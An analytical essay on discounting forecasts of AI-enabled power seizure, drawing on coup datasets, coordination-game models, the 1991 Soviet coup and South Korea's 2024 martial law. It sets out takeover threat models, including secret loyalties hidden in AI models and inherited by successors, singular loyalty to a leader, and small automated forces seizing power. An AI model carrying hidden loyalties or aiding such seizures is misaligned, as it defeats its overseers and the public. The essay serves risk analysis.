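# How much friction and elite disunity should lower forecasts of AI-enabled power seizure

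## The forecasts and the four obstacles they must allow for

An AI-enabled power seizure happens when a small group takes control of a state illegitimately, using artificial intelligence to do work that once needed many people. Nobody has yet carried one out. The group could be generals, executives at an AI company, or people around a president or prime minister who holds office lawfully but takes powers the law does not grant. Political scientists call this last case a self-coup. Self-coups often have no decisive day. They tend to complete a consolidation, the process by which a ruler already in office removes rivals and checks. Loyalists fill the courts and then the legislature, and eventually observers notice that the old constitutional order has gone.

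Some researchers now estimate the probability of AI-enabled power seizures. They have to allow for the many past plots and programmes that failed because the plotters could not act together, their allies split, the machinery did not work or the public refused to go along. Such obstacles are forms of friction, which is anything that makes a plan to take or hold power fail, slow down or need more resources than expected. A discount is the factor by which a forecaster lowers a probability to allow for friction.

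### Why AI might remove the need for followers

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the AI strategy research institute Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar set out the case for worry, starting with rulers' dependence on other people. Even a dictator needs soldiers to carry weapons, officials to run ministries and workers to keep the economy going. Any of them can refuse an order, and the three researchers regard that reluctance as a crucial check on power throughout history. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) likewise argues that a dictator relies on a coalition to help administer the state and prevent uprisings, but would no longer need it if AI that follows the dictator's commands could do that work.

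The argument concerns AI that surpasses the best human experts at weapons development, strategy, persuasion and cyber attack, and that can control robots good enough to replace soldiers. Forethought's researchers considered such AI far more capable than the systems of April 2025, but noted that many people in the field thought it plausible within five or ten years. They identified three risk factors.

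Singular loyalty is an AI system's obedience to one person or small group above the law or the institution. The researchers do not expect it by default, because military and government systems would face close scrutiny. They worry about a crisis in which a head of state insists, as commander-in-chief, that military machines follow his orders, and the builders train them to obey both the law and the leader without settling which takes priority. Developers can also train AI systems to refuse such loyalty. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* recounts that Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models likens Claude to a soldier who refuses to shoot at peaceful protesters, and tells it to refuse help with illegitimate concentrations of power even when Anthropic asks. Such training tries to build in defection, which is the refusal, desertion or change of sides by soldiers, police or officials,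 but it protects nobody if the owner can quietly remove it.

An AI system with a secret loyalty appears to serve its institution while advancing someone else's interests. The person most likely to create one is the head of an AI company. After replacing human engineers with obedient AI systems, this person could tell those systems to hide a loyalty in the next generation of models. Those models would build the loyalty into their successors, and eventually a model that inherited it would be used in military equipment. By 2025, researchers had trained models with hidden objectives, but these were basic and easy to discover.

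Exclusive access means that only a few people can use the strongest systems. Rising costs reduce the number of developers, and safety concerns keep dangerous capabilities off the market. Automated research would also leave fewer employees with a reason to use the best models. A mild version of exclusive access occurred in 2026, when Anthropic judged its model Claude Mythos too dangerous for public release and limited it to its own staff, a small set of customers and partners doing defensive security work. *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos?*, a forum post on the episode, considers the restriction sensible but objects that it left one private company deciding who could defend themselves against a strategically important tool. The post also predicts that rivals will catch up quickly. If they do, this kind of exclusivity will last only months, and a plotter would have to act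 within that time.

Forethought derives several routes to a coup from these ingredients. A head of state could order machines to take the capital, relying on a flawed command structure that puts the leader's orders first. An executive could activate hidden loyalties in systems that the army bought without knowing about them. Someone with a large lead in hacking could break into many autonomous weapons at once, disable some and use the rest. A company or an official could secretly build a robot force too quickly for anyone to intervene. Officers could stage a conventional coup, with AI helping to persuade the rest of the army that it has already succeeded. Or an elected leader could use AI for campaign strategy, surveillance and selective prosecution until no effective check on their power remains.

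The military routes do not require control of a whole army. Hadshar's *Extreme power concentration*, a profile for the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, mentions that 60 troops deposed the president of Dahomey in 1967 and that ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson said that a tenth of an automated force could likewise be enough, provided the other nine-tenths default to doing nothing in a constitutional crisis.

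### An attempt, a seizure and lasting concentration

Published probabilities in this field refer to different things. Some are for an attempt, which is a bid for power whether or not it succeeds. Others are for a successful seizure, in which a group gains control of a state, or for power concentration, the wider outcome in which very few people make the important decisions, with or without a coup.

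Asked on AXRP for the chance of a successful AI-enabled coup in the United States, Davidson said 10%, but he called the figure "very made up" and gave no date. He thinks it likely that very few companies will develop superintelligent AI and that their leaders will want somewhat more power than they have. He is more doubtful that anyone will take a flagrant step such as planting a secret loyalty, and that the scheme would then work technically. At 40% each, those two steps come to 16%, which he treated as roughly the same range. He then wondered whether the total should be higher, since a company and a head of state offer separate routes. The 10% therefore already reflects doubts about whether anyone would act and whether the scheme would work technically, so a forecaster who discounts it again for those obstacles counts them twice.

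The 10% is the probability that a seizure succeeds, so the probability of an attempt must be at least as high. It also doesn't measure democratic decline in general. For its survey *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts in May and June 2026 how many of the world's ten largest economies would be authoritarian by 2040. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert saw a roughly 25% chance that at least two of the eight current democracies on the list would become authoritarian, joining China and Russia. Without that condition, the median expert expected the count to stay about the same. The question covers backsliding from any cause, so the 25% is not an estimate of the probability of an AI-enabled seizure.

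A seizure can also fall well short of lasting concentration of power. 80,000 Hours observes that no single institution, not even the world's most powerful government, makes all the important decisions today. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, set three conditions for an extreme case: AI enables a small group to acquire power, the group uses it to disempower most people severely, and the result becomes so entrenched that others cannot meaningfully contest or reverse it. A junta that falls after two years meets at most the first two conditions. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise requires anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment to explain why the available mechanisms of correction would fail.

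Power can also become concentrated without a coup. In a March 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar described a scenario in which the United States still holds elections, but political parties choose their candidates with the help of biased AI systems run by big technology companies, voters without jobs back whoever offers the best handouts, and a small group of oligarchs settles foreign policy and investment. Hadshar and Davidson both take power grabs seriously, but Hadshar gives more weight to wealth and to the erosion of the public's ability to understand events. This difference matters a good deal for forecasts because an obstacle that stops a military coup may do nothing to prevent the scenario Hadshar describes.

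### Four kinds of friction

Coordination failure occurs when people who would join or obey a plan hold back because they doubt that others will. A coup is a coordination game, in which each person's best choice depends on what they expect the others to do. A possible example, mentioned on AXRP, is the 2023 march on Moscow that Yevgeny Prigozhin, the head of a Russian mercenary force, started and then abandoned on the way. It was a coordination failure if he was counting on regular officers to join him and stopped when they did not.

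Elite disunity is rivalry or disagreement among those whose cooperation a ruler or plotter needs, such as generals, ministers, company heads and judges. Donald Trump faced a mild form of it when he sought the US military's help in deterring protests and met resistance within it. Elite disunity is easily confused with coordination failure, but the remedies differ. Officers who privately favour a coup but doubt one another need only a convincing signal that it is under way, whereas plotters may have to bribe, threaten or replace officers who oppose it.

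Technical underperformance means that a system does less in real institutions than its builders promised. Suppose a company has hidden a loyalty in its main AI model. Davidson said on AXRP that hundreds of specialised systems, rather than this model, would probably control the drones. The loyalty might not carry over into all of them, and they would run in equipment from contractors whose own reviewers look for flaws. Old copies of the model would also be a risk to the plotters, since a test invented five years later could expose the loyalty.

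Mass resistance means protest, strikes and non-cooperation by large numbers of ordinary people. Davidson's example is a military government in Ghana that gave way to a more democratic one after discontent spread through many parts of society. Although the soldiers' coup had succeeded, they still needed other people to make the country function.

Some friction prevents a seizure of power, but some only delays it. Davidson gives the example of Venezuela's head of state, whose opponents once jailed him, but who got out, won re-election and became an autocrat. Anyone who judged the case on the day of the arrest would have counted it as a failed seizure. Hadshar sees a similar risk in slow military procurement, and told 80,000 Hours that it was a reason for more worry, because armed forces that adopt AI slowly may not develop a habit of careful vetting and may then adopt it all at once under pressure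 from a rival.

How much a delay should lower a forecast depends on the forecast's end date. If the forecast covers the years to 2030, an obstacle that delays a plot until 2035 lowers it as much as one that stops the plot entirely. If the forecast has no end date, as with Davidson's 10%, a delay lowers the probability only to the extent that something can happen in the meantime to make a seizure less likely, such as voters removing the leader or a competitor developing equally strong systems.

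### The case that power stays distributed

The 80,000 Hours profile summarises the sceptical case under the heading "Power might remain distributed by default". AI might turn out less powerful than forecasts of a power seizure assume, with a low ceiling on abilities such as persuasion. In particular, the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research might prove weak, and then no developer could gain and keep a large lead. Existing institutions might also cope. Regulators could redistribute the gains from automation and stop the misuse of large AI workforces, and people who hold power now, including voters, civil society and the media, will try very hard to keep it. Finally, people may fear that AI is misaligned, meaning that it does not reliably pursue the goals of its makers or users. They would then deploy less of it, and a would-be usurper would hesitate to rely on systems that might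 act against him.

Under the argument about existing institutions, powerful people will defend their position if they can tell what is going on. Much of the dispute is about whether they could. Secret loyalties, hidden capabilities and speed would all make it harder, and in the 2026 interview Hadshar called the loss of this understanding "the big worry".

The argument from misalignment has been discussed in more detail. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, suggested to Davidson that an executive who can build a secretly loyal system has good reason to suspect that the system has secret goals of its own. Davidson replied that a company that already trusts a model enough to deploy it widely would not become much more afraid of it by adding a loyalty. He conceded that a coup would probably require deploying the model faster than planned, and that companies worried about misalignment would hesitate.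 Fear of misalignment is therefore a real obstacle, but it would deter the most reckless developers least.

80,000 Hours lists reasons for doubt and concludes that extreme concentration of power is "far from guaranteed" but still probable enough to be very concerning. It gives no numerical estimate. Hadshar also co-wrote the Forethought report, so the two documents should not count as independent judgements. Hadshar's concern depends on further AI progress. If AI had stopped advancing in March 2026, Hadshar would have expected only moderate concentration, within the historical range.

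### How large a discount, and for how long

A forecaster therefore needs to know how much friction should lower the forecast, and whether that reduction will last as AI improves. History can help estimate its size. It is a less certain guide to how long the reduction will last, because almost every past plotter needed human followers, and the reduction may shrink if machines replace them.

The choice of cases can determine the conclusion. South Korea's president declared martial law in December 2024, but it collapsed within six hours. A forecaster who studied only such failures would conclude that friction nearly always stops attempts to seize power. The evidence therefore also includes Xi Jinping's successful consolidation of power in China. Myanmar's army has held the capital since its 2021 coup despite mass resistance. Two attempts to run a state by computer, the Soviet OGAS network and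 the US Department of Government Efficiency, are evidence about technical underperformance, and the quarrels among the people who control AI are evidence about elite disunity.

Even a balanced list of coup attempts has a selection effect, because people attempt only the coups they judge promising. A general who sounds out two colleagues, finds them doubtful and gives up is not counted among failed coups, even though friction stopped him more completely than it stopped those who tried.

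## Coup attempts since 1945 and the failed Soviet coup of 1991

Roughly half of the coup attempts on record since the middle of the twentieth century succeeded. A forecaster would be wrong to allow for friction by simply halving the estimated chance that some group will want to take over a state, partly because of which events researchers count as coups, but mostly because of how plotters decide whether to act.

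### What the datasets count

Powell and Thyne's *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* provides a standard list of coup attempts. The list includes any illegal and visible attempt by soldiers or other members of the state elite to remove the chief executive. An attempt counts as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days, a threshold that Powell and Thyne admit is somewhat arbitrary. They found 457 attempts in 94 countries, of which 227 succeeded and 230 failed.

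To compile their list of coup attempts, Powell and Thyne checked the events in 14 earlier datasets and discarded hundreds. They excluded 167 events in which nobody had openly moved against the government, most of which were plots or rumours. Another 153 were rebel fighting. They also removed 52 self-coups, because a leader already in office is not trying to unseat the executive. They maintain the list online. After a coup attempt in Niger on 29 August 2026, they added a provisional entry and promised to code the outcome within a week.

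The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, at the University of Illinois, uses a broader definition. It covers any organised effort to remove a national executive suddenly and irregularly, or to displace the top level of another branch of government, including self-coups and efforts by people outside the state. From 1945 to early 2026, the project lists 472 realised coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies, which are plots thwarted before the plotters acted. The success rate is 54% if conspiracies are left out and 41% if they count as failures.

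Other lists give similar totals. Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz (2021), in *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy*, compared six datasets, whose success rates run from about 40% to 51%. Their own has 477 military coup attempts between 1950 and 2017, almost the same as the 475 in Powell and Thyne's updated list, though they dropped 34 of Powell and Thyne's events and added 37 others. They also required plotters to hold power for ten days to count as successful.

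All these lists probably miss more failed coups than successful ones, because a foiled plot is easier to overlook than a new president. The Cline Center's registry grew from 975 events in December 2022 to 1,161 in February 2026. Some of the additions were recent coups, but Cline Center researchers found 113 of the additions by going through another dataset and the events that Powell and Thyne had discarded. Realised coups accounted for only 31 of the 186-event increase.

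The treatment of self-coups matters more for forecasts of AI-enabled seizure. Several of the routes that worry Forethought start with a head of state, and Powell and Thyne's 50% success rate includes no such cases. Their definition would exclude both South Korea's six hours of martial law in 2024 and the storming of the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. However, the Cline Center's *It Was an Attempted Auto-Coup* (2022) classifies the storming of the Capitol as both an attempted self-coup and an attempted coup by dissidents. The Center reasoned that some groups had organised in advance and meant to take over Congress's authority to certify the election, and that credible evidence showed President Trump's active involvement.

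### Few cases from rich democracies

Powell and Thyne count 169 coup attempts in Africa and 145 in the Americas, but only 12 in Europe, four of which succeeded. Poverty is a large part of the pattern. According to the Institute for Advanced Study's *Are Military Coups Going Out of Style?*, written around 2016, 22 of the 29 coups and attempts since 2010 were in countries in the bottom tier of the United Nations' Human Development Index. Thailand is the main exception, with around twenty coups since 1932 despite decades of fast growth. Regime type also matters. Timoneda and co-authors note that nearly three-quarters of all coup attempts occur in dictatorships.

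So the overall success rate is weak evidence about the United States or Western Europe, where there have been too few attempts to calculate a meaningful rate. The selection effect may explain why attempts are so rare there, if officers in rich democracies never try because they expect nobody to follow them.

### Battles, elections and coordination games

*Seizing Power* (2014), by the political scientist Naunihal Singh, examines why some coup attempts fail and others succeed. It draws on 471 attempts between 1950 and 2000, of which 238 succeeded, and on long interviews with people who had taken part in coups in Ghana.

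The two sides in a coup belong to the same army and want to rule the country rather than wreck it, so they avoid heavy fighting and usually give up once events turn against them. Singh therefore rejects the common view that a coup is like a battle, which the stronger or more skilful side wins. He also rejects the common view that it is like an election among the officers, which the more popular side wins. Most of the Ghanaian officers told him that they had wanted to be on the winning side and to keep their soldiers alive, and that their political beliefs had had little to do with their choice.

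In Singh's account, a coup is a coordination game. An officer who backs the losers may face prison or execution, so he supports whichever side he expects his fellow officers to support. This explains why plotters rush to the radio station. They need to persuade the military that almost everyone in it already backs the coup and that resistance is minor, as the political science site Good Authority summarises the argument. Singh calls this "making a fact". A message that is false when broadcast can become true because officers believe it. In WNYC Studios' *Breaking News Consumers Handbook Military Coup Edition*, Singh said that plotters first create doubt about whether the government is still in charge, then take its place.

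The main statistical support is that coups succeed more often when their leaders rank higher. Singh sorts 471 attempts by whether their leaders came from the top of the military (usually generals), the middle (majors to colonels) or the bottom (captains and below). The middle and bottom account for 197, which leaves 274 from the top. Singh argues that generals do better because they have the contacts and authority to make a coup's success look certain. Albrecht and colleagues compare political insiders with outsiders instead, and also find that coups from the top are much more likely to succeed.

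In a review of *Seizing Power* published under the same title, Sutton (2016) objects that generals may have more force at their disposal. The correlation alone cannot settle this, but Singh points out that majors and colonels command the fighting units. If coups were battles, we would expect those officers to do at least as well as generals, but they do worse.

Plotters can follow Singh's advice and still lose. In July 2016 Turkish rebels seized television stations and announced that they had taken over. But they had failed to capture President Erdoğan, who addressed the nation through an aide's phone. Crowds surrounded the tanks, and all the major opposition parties condemned the coup. Orbach (2017) concludes in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* that no single broadcast can establish a coup as a fact in a country with many channels and social media.

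Orbach also uses two older cases to argue that Singh underrates ideology. In July 1944 German plotters assured their fellow officers that the whole army was with them, but nobody believed them once it became clear that Hitler was alive. In February 1936 Japanese rebels held much of central Tokyo and seemed to be winning over undecided officers until the emperor ordered the army to put them down. These cases show that beliefs matter, but perhaps not in a way that weakens the coordination theory much. Even a Japanese officer who did not revere the emperor had reason to obey if he knew that the other officers would.

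Turkey is also the main evidence against Singh's view that popular opinion has no effect on coups. Singh wrote of the idea that it does, "there is no evidence to support it," in a passage reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Are military coups based on popular opinion?* (2016). Esen and Gumuscu (2017) describe July 2016 as the first time in modern Turkish history that a civilian government stopped a coup by calling out its supporters. They add that mid-level officers led the attempt, which was weaker from the outset than earlier Turkish coups, so we can't tell whether the crowds would have stopped senior generals. ICNC's *Civil Resistance Against Coups* (2017) examines other cases in which the public mobilised and finds that the vast majority of these mobilisations were not extensively planned. It suggests that prepared populations could stop more coups. That is plausible, but a study of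 cases with mobilisation cannot show how often coups succeed because nobody comes out to resist them.

### Coups with very few soldiers

The coordination theory can explain coups by forces too small to have won a battle, such as the 60 soldiers in Dahomey, the 150 who seized Gabon's president in February 1964, and the ten whom Jerry Rawlings led in Ghana in 1981. These numbers are approximate and exclude people who joined after the first move.

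Ten soldiers are too few to defeat an army, but they can take over a country if the rest of the army decides that resistance is pointless. Rawlings had already ruled Ghana after a coup in 1979, so officers who heard that he was back had more reason to take the news seriously than they would have had with a stranger.

The Gabonese coup ended differently. French paratroopers restored the president within two days, so the coup failed under the seven-day rule. The soldiers had solved the coordination problem within their own small army, but France was not part of that coordination. Choosing only striking examples is also a risk. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* mentions that several groups tried and failed to overthrow Rawlings in the early 1980s, but people who argue that a coup needs few soldiers don't cite those failures.

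These cases support Davidson's argument that a small part of an automated force could be enough to seize power if the rest does nothing. But they also show that some plotters needed few followers but did need many armed people to stay out of the way. A machine that replaces ten soldiers does not by itself keep those people from intervening.

### Moscow, August 1991

The Soviet coup attempt of 1991 was the reverse of Ghana, because the plotters had nearly all the force and lost. On 19 August a committee of senior officials announced that it had taken over from President Mikhail Gorbachev, whom the plotters had confined to his holiday house in Crimea. The committee included the defence minister, the interior minister and the head of the KGB, the Soviet security service, who together controlled almost every armed body in the country. They sent tanks into Moscow.

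The plotters did not arrest Boris Yeltsin, the recently elected president of Russia, which was then one of the Soviet republics. Yeltsin went to the Russian parliament building, denounced the coup from the top of a tank and became the centre of the resistance. Crowds gathered to protect the building. In Singh's account, as Orbach summarises it, Yeltsin's side then won the contest over what people believed. It ran an extensive misinformation campaign that portrayed the plotters as feeble old men without support and claimed that soldiers were deserting them in large numbers. The plotters had planned to storm the parliament, but they cancelled the attack at the last moment because by then they were almost certain that their troops would not obey. The coup collapsed on 21 August.

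If force alone decided coups, the committee should have won easily. The Strategy Bridge calls the 1991 attempt the "least-likely case" for a failure because top military leaders supported it. It was also a coup from the top, and those usually succeed. High rank can help plotters convince others that they have already won, but this committee wasted that advantage.

It is less clear which kind of friction was involved. If the troops seemed likely to hold back only because they had heard that others were refusing, the problem was coordination failure, and a more convincing broadcast might have saved the coup. If many officers were unwilling to fire on Russian civilians, no broadcast would have helped. Singh's evidence shows that the plotters expected disobedience, but it cannot show what would have happened if they had given the order.

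The difference matters for forecasts. Machines that obeyed the committee would have removed both problems on the night of the attack, because the attack would no longer have depended on soldiers who were unsure what other units were doing or who objected to the target. AI that only spread the plotters' message would have helped with the uncertainty about other units but not with the objections, and Yeltsin could have used it too.

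### A model of the decision to join

*Empirical Global Games of Regime Change* (Baker, Eltokhy and Guo, 2026) puts this reasoning into mathematical form by applying a standard model to the record of coups. Each potential participant (an officer, a politician or an ordinary citizen) decides whether to join. The coup succeeds if the share who join, A, is at least as large as the strength of the regime, θ (theta). A participant gains b if the coup succeeds and loses k if it fails. Anyone who stays out neither gains nor loses.

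If θ is zero or less, the regime falls even if nobody joins the coup, and if θ is above 1, no coup can succeed. Between those values, the outcome depends on what people expect others to do. If everybody knew θ exactly, either everyone would join and the coup would succeed, or nobody would join and it wouldn't happen. Both outcomes would be stable, so the model couldn't predict which would occur.

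A global game solves this by giving each person a slightly different private estimate of θ. People join if their estimate is below some cut-off. Imagine an officer whose estimate is exactly at the cut-off. If the private estimates are very precise and nobody had much idea of θ beforehand, this officer cannot tell whether most of the others have higher or lower estimates. Any level of participation from zero to 100% seems equally likely. Let θ* be the strength of the strongest regime that falls. The officer then sees a chance of 1 − θ* that enough people will join. At the cut-off, joining and staying out must be equally attractive:

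(1 − θ*) × b = θ* × k, which gives θ* = b/(b + k).

θ* is the strength below which regimes fall. Baker and colleagues set k to 1, so b measures the benefit of success relative to the cost of failure, and their threshold becomes b/(1 + b).

Suppose participants lose three times as much from failure as they gain from success, so b = 1 and k = 3. The threshold is then 0.25, and a regime of strength 0.4 survives only because potential participants fail to coordinate. If 40% of them joined, they would overthrow it and all benefit, but each would need to be 75% sure of success before joining.

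If machines do half of the work, the coup needs only half as many people. The regime then falls if 20% join, and everybody joins because 0.2 is below the threshold of 0.25. The regime was safe before and now falls, even though the participants' goals and the penalty they face haven't changed.

| Situation | Participation needed | Threshold b/(b + k) | Regime of strength 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No machines, b = 1, k = 3 | 0.40 | 0.25 | Survives |
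| Machines halve the participation needed | 0.20 | 0.25 | Falls |
| Machines halve it, but the penalty rises to k = 5 | 0.20 | 0.17 | Survives |
| No machines, but the penalty falls to k = 1 | 0.40 | 0.50 | Falls |

The change is sudden. If machines cut the participation needed by a third, to about 0.27, the regime would still survive, and a forecaster watching from outside would see no effect. The change is more gradual for a regime of unknown strength. If every value of θ between 0 and 1 is equally likely, halving the participation needed raises the chance of overthrow from 25% to 50%. If machines could do all the work, no participation would be needed, and coordination failure would offer no protection, whatever the penalty.

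The calculation leaves out automated defence by the government, which would raise θ. If the government automates as fast as the plotters do, the regime of strength 0.4 is as hard to overthrow as before.

### What the estimates can and cannot show

Baker and colleagues fitted their model to Cline Center data on about 130 countries from 1950 to 2021, with one observation per country per year. About 8% of the observations contain coup activity, with 463 failures and 376 successes. Because some of the other data are missing, the preferred version of the model uses only 5,076 observations with 398 coups.

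The clearest results concern the benefits of a coup, which the researchers infer from how often people attempt one. Benefits are lower in countries that are richer, more democratic or growing faster, and in those whose regimes have lasted longer. When the researchers simulated a world in which every country scored one standard deviation higher on a standard democracy index, the number of coups fell by only about 7%. Income has a separate effect, so rich democracies could still be much less prone to coups than other states.

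A second simulation varied the strength of regimes, using a measure of coup-proofing, the steps rulers take to try to protect themselves from their own armed forces. Countries with more coup-proofing had weaker regimes, perhaps because rulers in danger adopt more of it. Raising the measure by one standard deviation produced about 16% more successful coups and 12% fewer failed ones, while the number of attempts did not change.

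More reliable information reduced the number of coups that failed despite wide participation from three to about one, but left the overall success rate almost unchanged. If that result carried over, AI tools that only helped officers judge a government's strength would matter much less than machines that replaced the officers.

These estimates are weak evidence. The researchers present the simulations as illustrations, and the regime-strength results are based on a few hundred coups. They had no figures for participation, so they assumed at least 90% participation in coups the dataset labels popular and at most 10% in those it labels conspiratorial. All 198 conspiratorial coups failed, compared with 13% of the popular ones. However, the Cline Center defines a conspiracy as a plot thwarted before anyone acted. If the label in the data has that meaning, those 198 coups failed by definition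 and do not support the model. Without them, the success rate in the sample rises from 45% to 59%.

Baker and colleagues acknowledge that laboratory experiments give only limited support to the global-game method of choosing between outcomes. The model also treats all participants as equally influential, whereas in Moscow a handful of ministers and unit commanders mattered more than thousands of others. Finally, it assumes that a coup attempt takes place whenever the benefits are positive, no matter how strong the regime is, though real plotters surely consider their chances first. Because of this assumption, weakening the regimes in the simulation did not add a single attempt.

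### Why about half of attempts succeed

Capozza (2026), in *When Coups Win*, explains coups mainly by the plotters' judgement. A small core of plotters watches its prospects and acts as soon as they justify the risk of hanging. The success rate of coups therefore measures the odds that plotters will accept and is not evidence about the regimes they attack.

As with the officer at the cut-off, if success gains the plotters b and failure loses them k, a plot is worth launching once its chance of success reaches k/(b + k). That threshold is 50% if the prize and the penalty are about equal. If the penalty is three times as large, the threshold is 75%, and recorded attempts would succeed three times for every failure, even if regimes were just as hard to overthrow as in the first case.

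Suppose plotters act only when they have a 50% chance of success. If ten groups reach that threshold in a given period, about five succeed. If AI then makes coups easier and thirty groups reach it, about fifteen succeed. The number of successful coups has tripled, but a forecaster who looks only at the success rate would conclude that nothing has changed, because it is still 50%.

The history of coups is at least consistent with this. The Institute for Advanced Study counts around a dozen attempts a year in the 1970s, about half of them successful, and four or five a year after 2010. Baker and colleagues also find that the success rate stayed fairly stable as attempts became less common. Powell and Thyne found a rise in the success rate after 2003, when 12 of 18 attempts succeeded, but if each attempt had a 50% chance of success, at least 12 of 18 would succeed about 12% of the time.

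Capozza's account also fits the small-force coups. In the model, a plotter's weight comes from arms, command and closeness to the ruler, so adding people achieves nothing, and success rates are highest for the plotters with the least firepower. Staying neutral is not safe, unlike in Baker and colleagues' model, where people who stay at home lose nothing. The winners purge the losers, which gives the undecided a reason to move early and means a reputation for brutality can help plotters. It helps only up to a point, since nobody wants to join a junta that may turn on its own supporters.

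The argument may be only partly right. It requires plotters to judge their chances fairly well, but Esen and Gumuscu describe the Turkish officers' miscalculations in 2016 as grave. If all plotters demanded the same odds, generals and captains would succeed equally often, which they don't. Capozza can reply that a captain has less to lose or more to gain, but then the theory needs a separate ratio of risk to reward for each group, and these ratios are hard to observe. A stable success rate might also have another cause. Baker and colleagues can explain the fall in attempts by a decline in the benefits of coups.

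In both models, making coups easier increases the number that succeed. In Baker and colleagues' model, this happens because a larger share of the same number of attempts succeed, whereas in Capozza's there are more attempts and the success rate stays the same. Capozza's assumption about plotters is more realistic, so forecasters should watch the number of attempts, and of plots that stop short of an attempt, at least as closely as the success rate.

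The 50% success rate leaves out plots that friction stopped before they began, so it does not capture the full effect of friction. A forecaster who takes the probability that someone would like to seize power and halves it will usually get too high an estimate. A figure near 50% is a rough guide to the chance that an actual attempt succeeds, but only for plotters who face a similar balance of risk and reward. An executive who could plant a secret loyalty in an AI system with little fear of discovery might accept a much lower chance of success than a colonel who would be shot for failing.

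### What a failed coup does to the incumbent

A failed coup can also leave power more concentrated than before. Timoneda and co-authors find that dictators who survive a coup tend to gather power in their own hands quickly. The attempt reveals that some colleagues are disloyal and gives the leader a reason and an opportunity to purge the rest. Turkey was not a closed dictatorship in 2016, but its government reacted similarly to the failed coup that year. It dismissed more than 100,000 public employees, and in 2017 Erdoğan won a referendum that replaced the parliamentary system with a powerful presidency.

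Friction defeated the officers in Turkey's July 2016 coup attempt, but their defeat also removed much of the friction that had restrained the president. A forecaster who records the attempt only as a failed seizure therefore misses the president's gain in power. A failed AI-enabled coup could have the same effect if the government used it to justify taking exclusive control of the strongest systems.

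A failed coup does not always strengthen the leader it targeted. Gorbachev returned to Moscow in August 1991 with little authority left. Yeltsin had led the resistance while Gorbachev was locked up in Crimea, whereas Erdoğan had called out the crowds himself in 2016. By the end of December 1991, the Soviet Union no longer existed.

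## South Korea's six hours of martial law, December 2024

On 3 December 2024 Yoon Suk Yeol, the elected president of South Korea, declared martial law and sent soldiers and police to stop the National Assembly from meeting. No president had declared martial law since 1980. This was a self-coup, because Yoon already held office lawfully. It failed in about six hours, and two years of court cases have produced an unusually detailed record of who obeyed which orders.

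### A year of talk and a missing pretext

Yoon, a conservative, faced an Assembly controlled by the opposition Democratic Party, which impeached his officials and cut his budget. Lieutenant General Yeo In-hyung, the head of military counterintelligence, later testified that Yoon had first mentioned "emergency action" in December 2023. At a dinner in March 2024, Yoon reportedly told his defence minister and intelligence chief that he would declare martial law soon, and both objected. The defence minister then phoned Yeo and Kim Yong-hyun, the head of presidential security, to discuss how to block the idea, but Yeo and Kim later helped Yoon impose martial law.

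In September Yoon moved the defence minister to another post and gave the job to Kim, whom he had known since high school. At his confirmation hearing Kim dismissed talk of martial law by asking, "Do you think the military would even follow the order?"

South Korea's constitution allows martial law only in a war or a comparable emergency, and the country faced neither when Yoon declared it in December 2024. According to The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges* (2026), an appeals court found that Yoon had approved drone flights into North Korea to provoke a response that would create the conditions for a declaration.

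### From the broadcast to the vote

At 22:17 Yoon met the prime minister and some of the cabinet for about five minutes. The Constitutional Court found in its April 2025 ruling, reprinted in English in *SPECIAL NOTE: The April 4 Impeachment Ruling*, that he gave the ministers no chance to state their opinions. He went on live television at 22:23 and declared martial law four minutes later. At 22:30 Kim told senior commanders by video link that he would punish anyone who disobeyed.

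Only the Assembly could legally end martial law against the president's will. *A Nightmare of Emergency Martial Law in South Korea* (Won, 2024) describes this power as a safeguard in the 1987 constitution. Ending martial law this way takes a majority of all 300 members, so 151 lawmakers had to reach the chamber before soldiers could stop them.

The opposition leader, Lee Jae-myung, set off for the National Assembly at once. Ahram Online's *24 hours of chaos* reports that by 22:40 he was livestreaming from his car and urging lawmakers and protesters to join him. Police had blocked every entrance by 23:04, so Lee and the Assembly's speaker climbed over a fence. At 23:25 the army chief issued a decree that banned all political activity, including the Assembly's, and put the media under military control.

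About 1,580 troops took part that night, with 107 vehicles and 12 helicopters. Of the troops, 187 went to three National Election Commission sites because Yoon suspected fraud in that year's parliamentary election. The special forces bound for the Assembly needed permission to fly through restricted airspace. They first asked at 22:48, but the capital's defense command refused several times because it did not know the purpose of the flights. It gave permission at 23:31. Helicopters then carried 240 soldiers to the Assembly in 24 flights, the last of them after the vote.

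Accounts differ on when the first soldiers arrived. One chronology places them outside the main building at 23:57, while Ahram Online reports helicopters landing from 00:27. Soldiers broke windows and got in at about 00:36. Assembly staff sprayed them with fire extinguishers and piled furniture against the chamber doors.

The session opened at 00:48. At about 00:50 Yoon and Kim ordered two commanders to break into the chamber and drag the lawmakers out. At 01:02 all 190 lawmakers present voted to lift martial law. *What unfolded on Tuesday night in Seoul* (The Korea Herald, 2024) puts the vote 157 minutes after the declaration. The soldiers began to leave at 01:11, and the Council on Foreign Relations reports that at least one of them bowed in apology. Yoon waited more than three hours before he accepted the vote on television, and his cabinet ended martial law at about 04:30.

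### Who slowed the operation down

The Constitutional Court attributed the quick vote to the resistance of citizens and to soldiers and police who performed their duties passively.

The clearest refusal came from Lieutenant General Kwak Jong-geun, the head of the special forces. Kwak told lawmakers that Yoon had personally ordered him to break down the door. He considered the order clearly illegal, told his troops not to enter the chamber and did not let individual soldiers carry live ammunition. Yoon had reason to expect loyalty from Kwak, because his government had promoted him after earlier administrations denied him the rank three times. Hong Jang-won, the deputy head of the intelligence service, also testified that he refused to help arrest Yoon's opponents. Kwak and Hong objected to the orders themselves, regardless of what their colleagues were doing, so their refusals are examples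 of elite disunity.

Obedience also varied from one order to the next. The national police chief, Cho Ji-ho, said he ignored a request to track politicians for arrest, but he did order the blockade of the Assembly.

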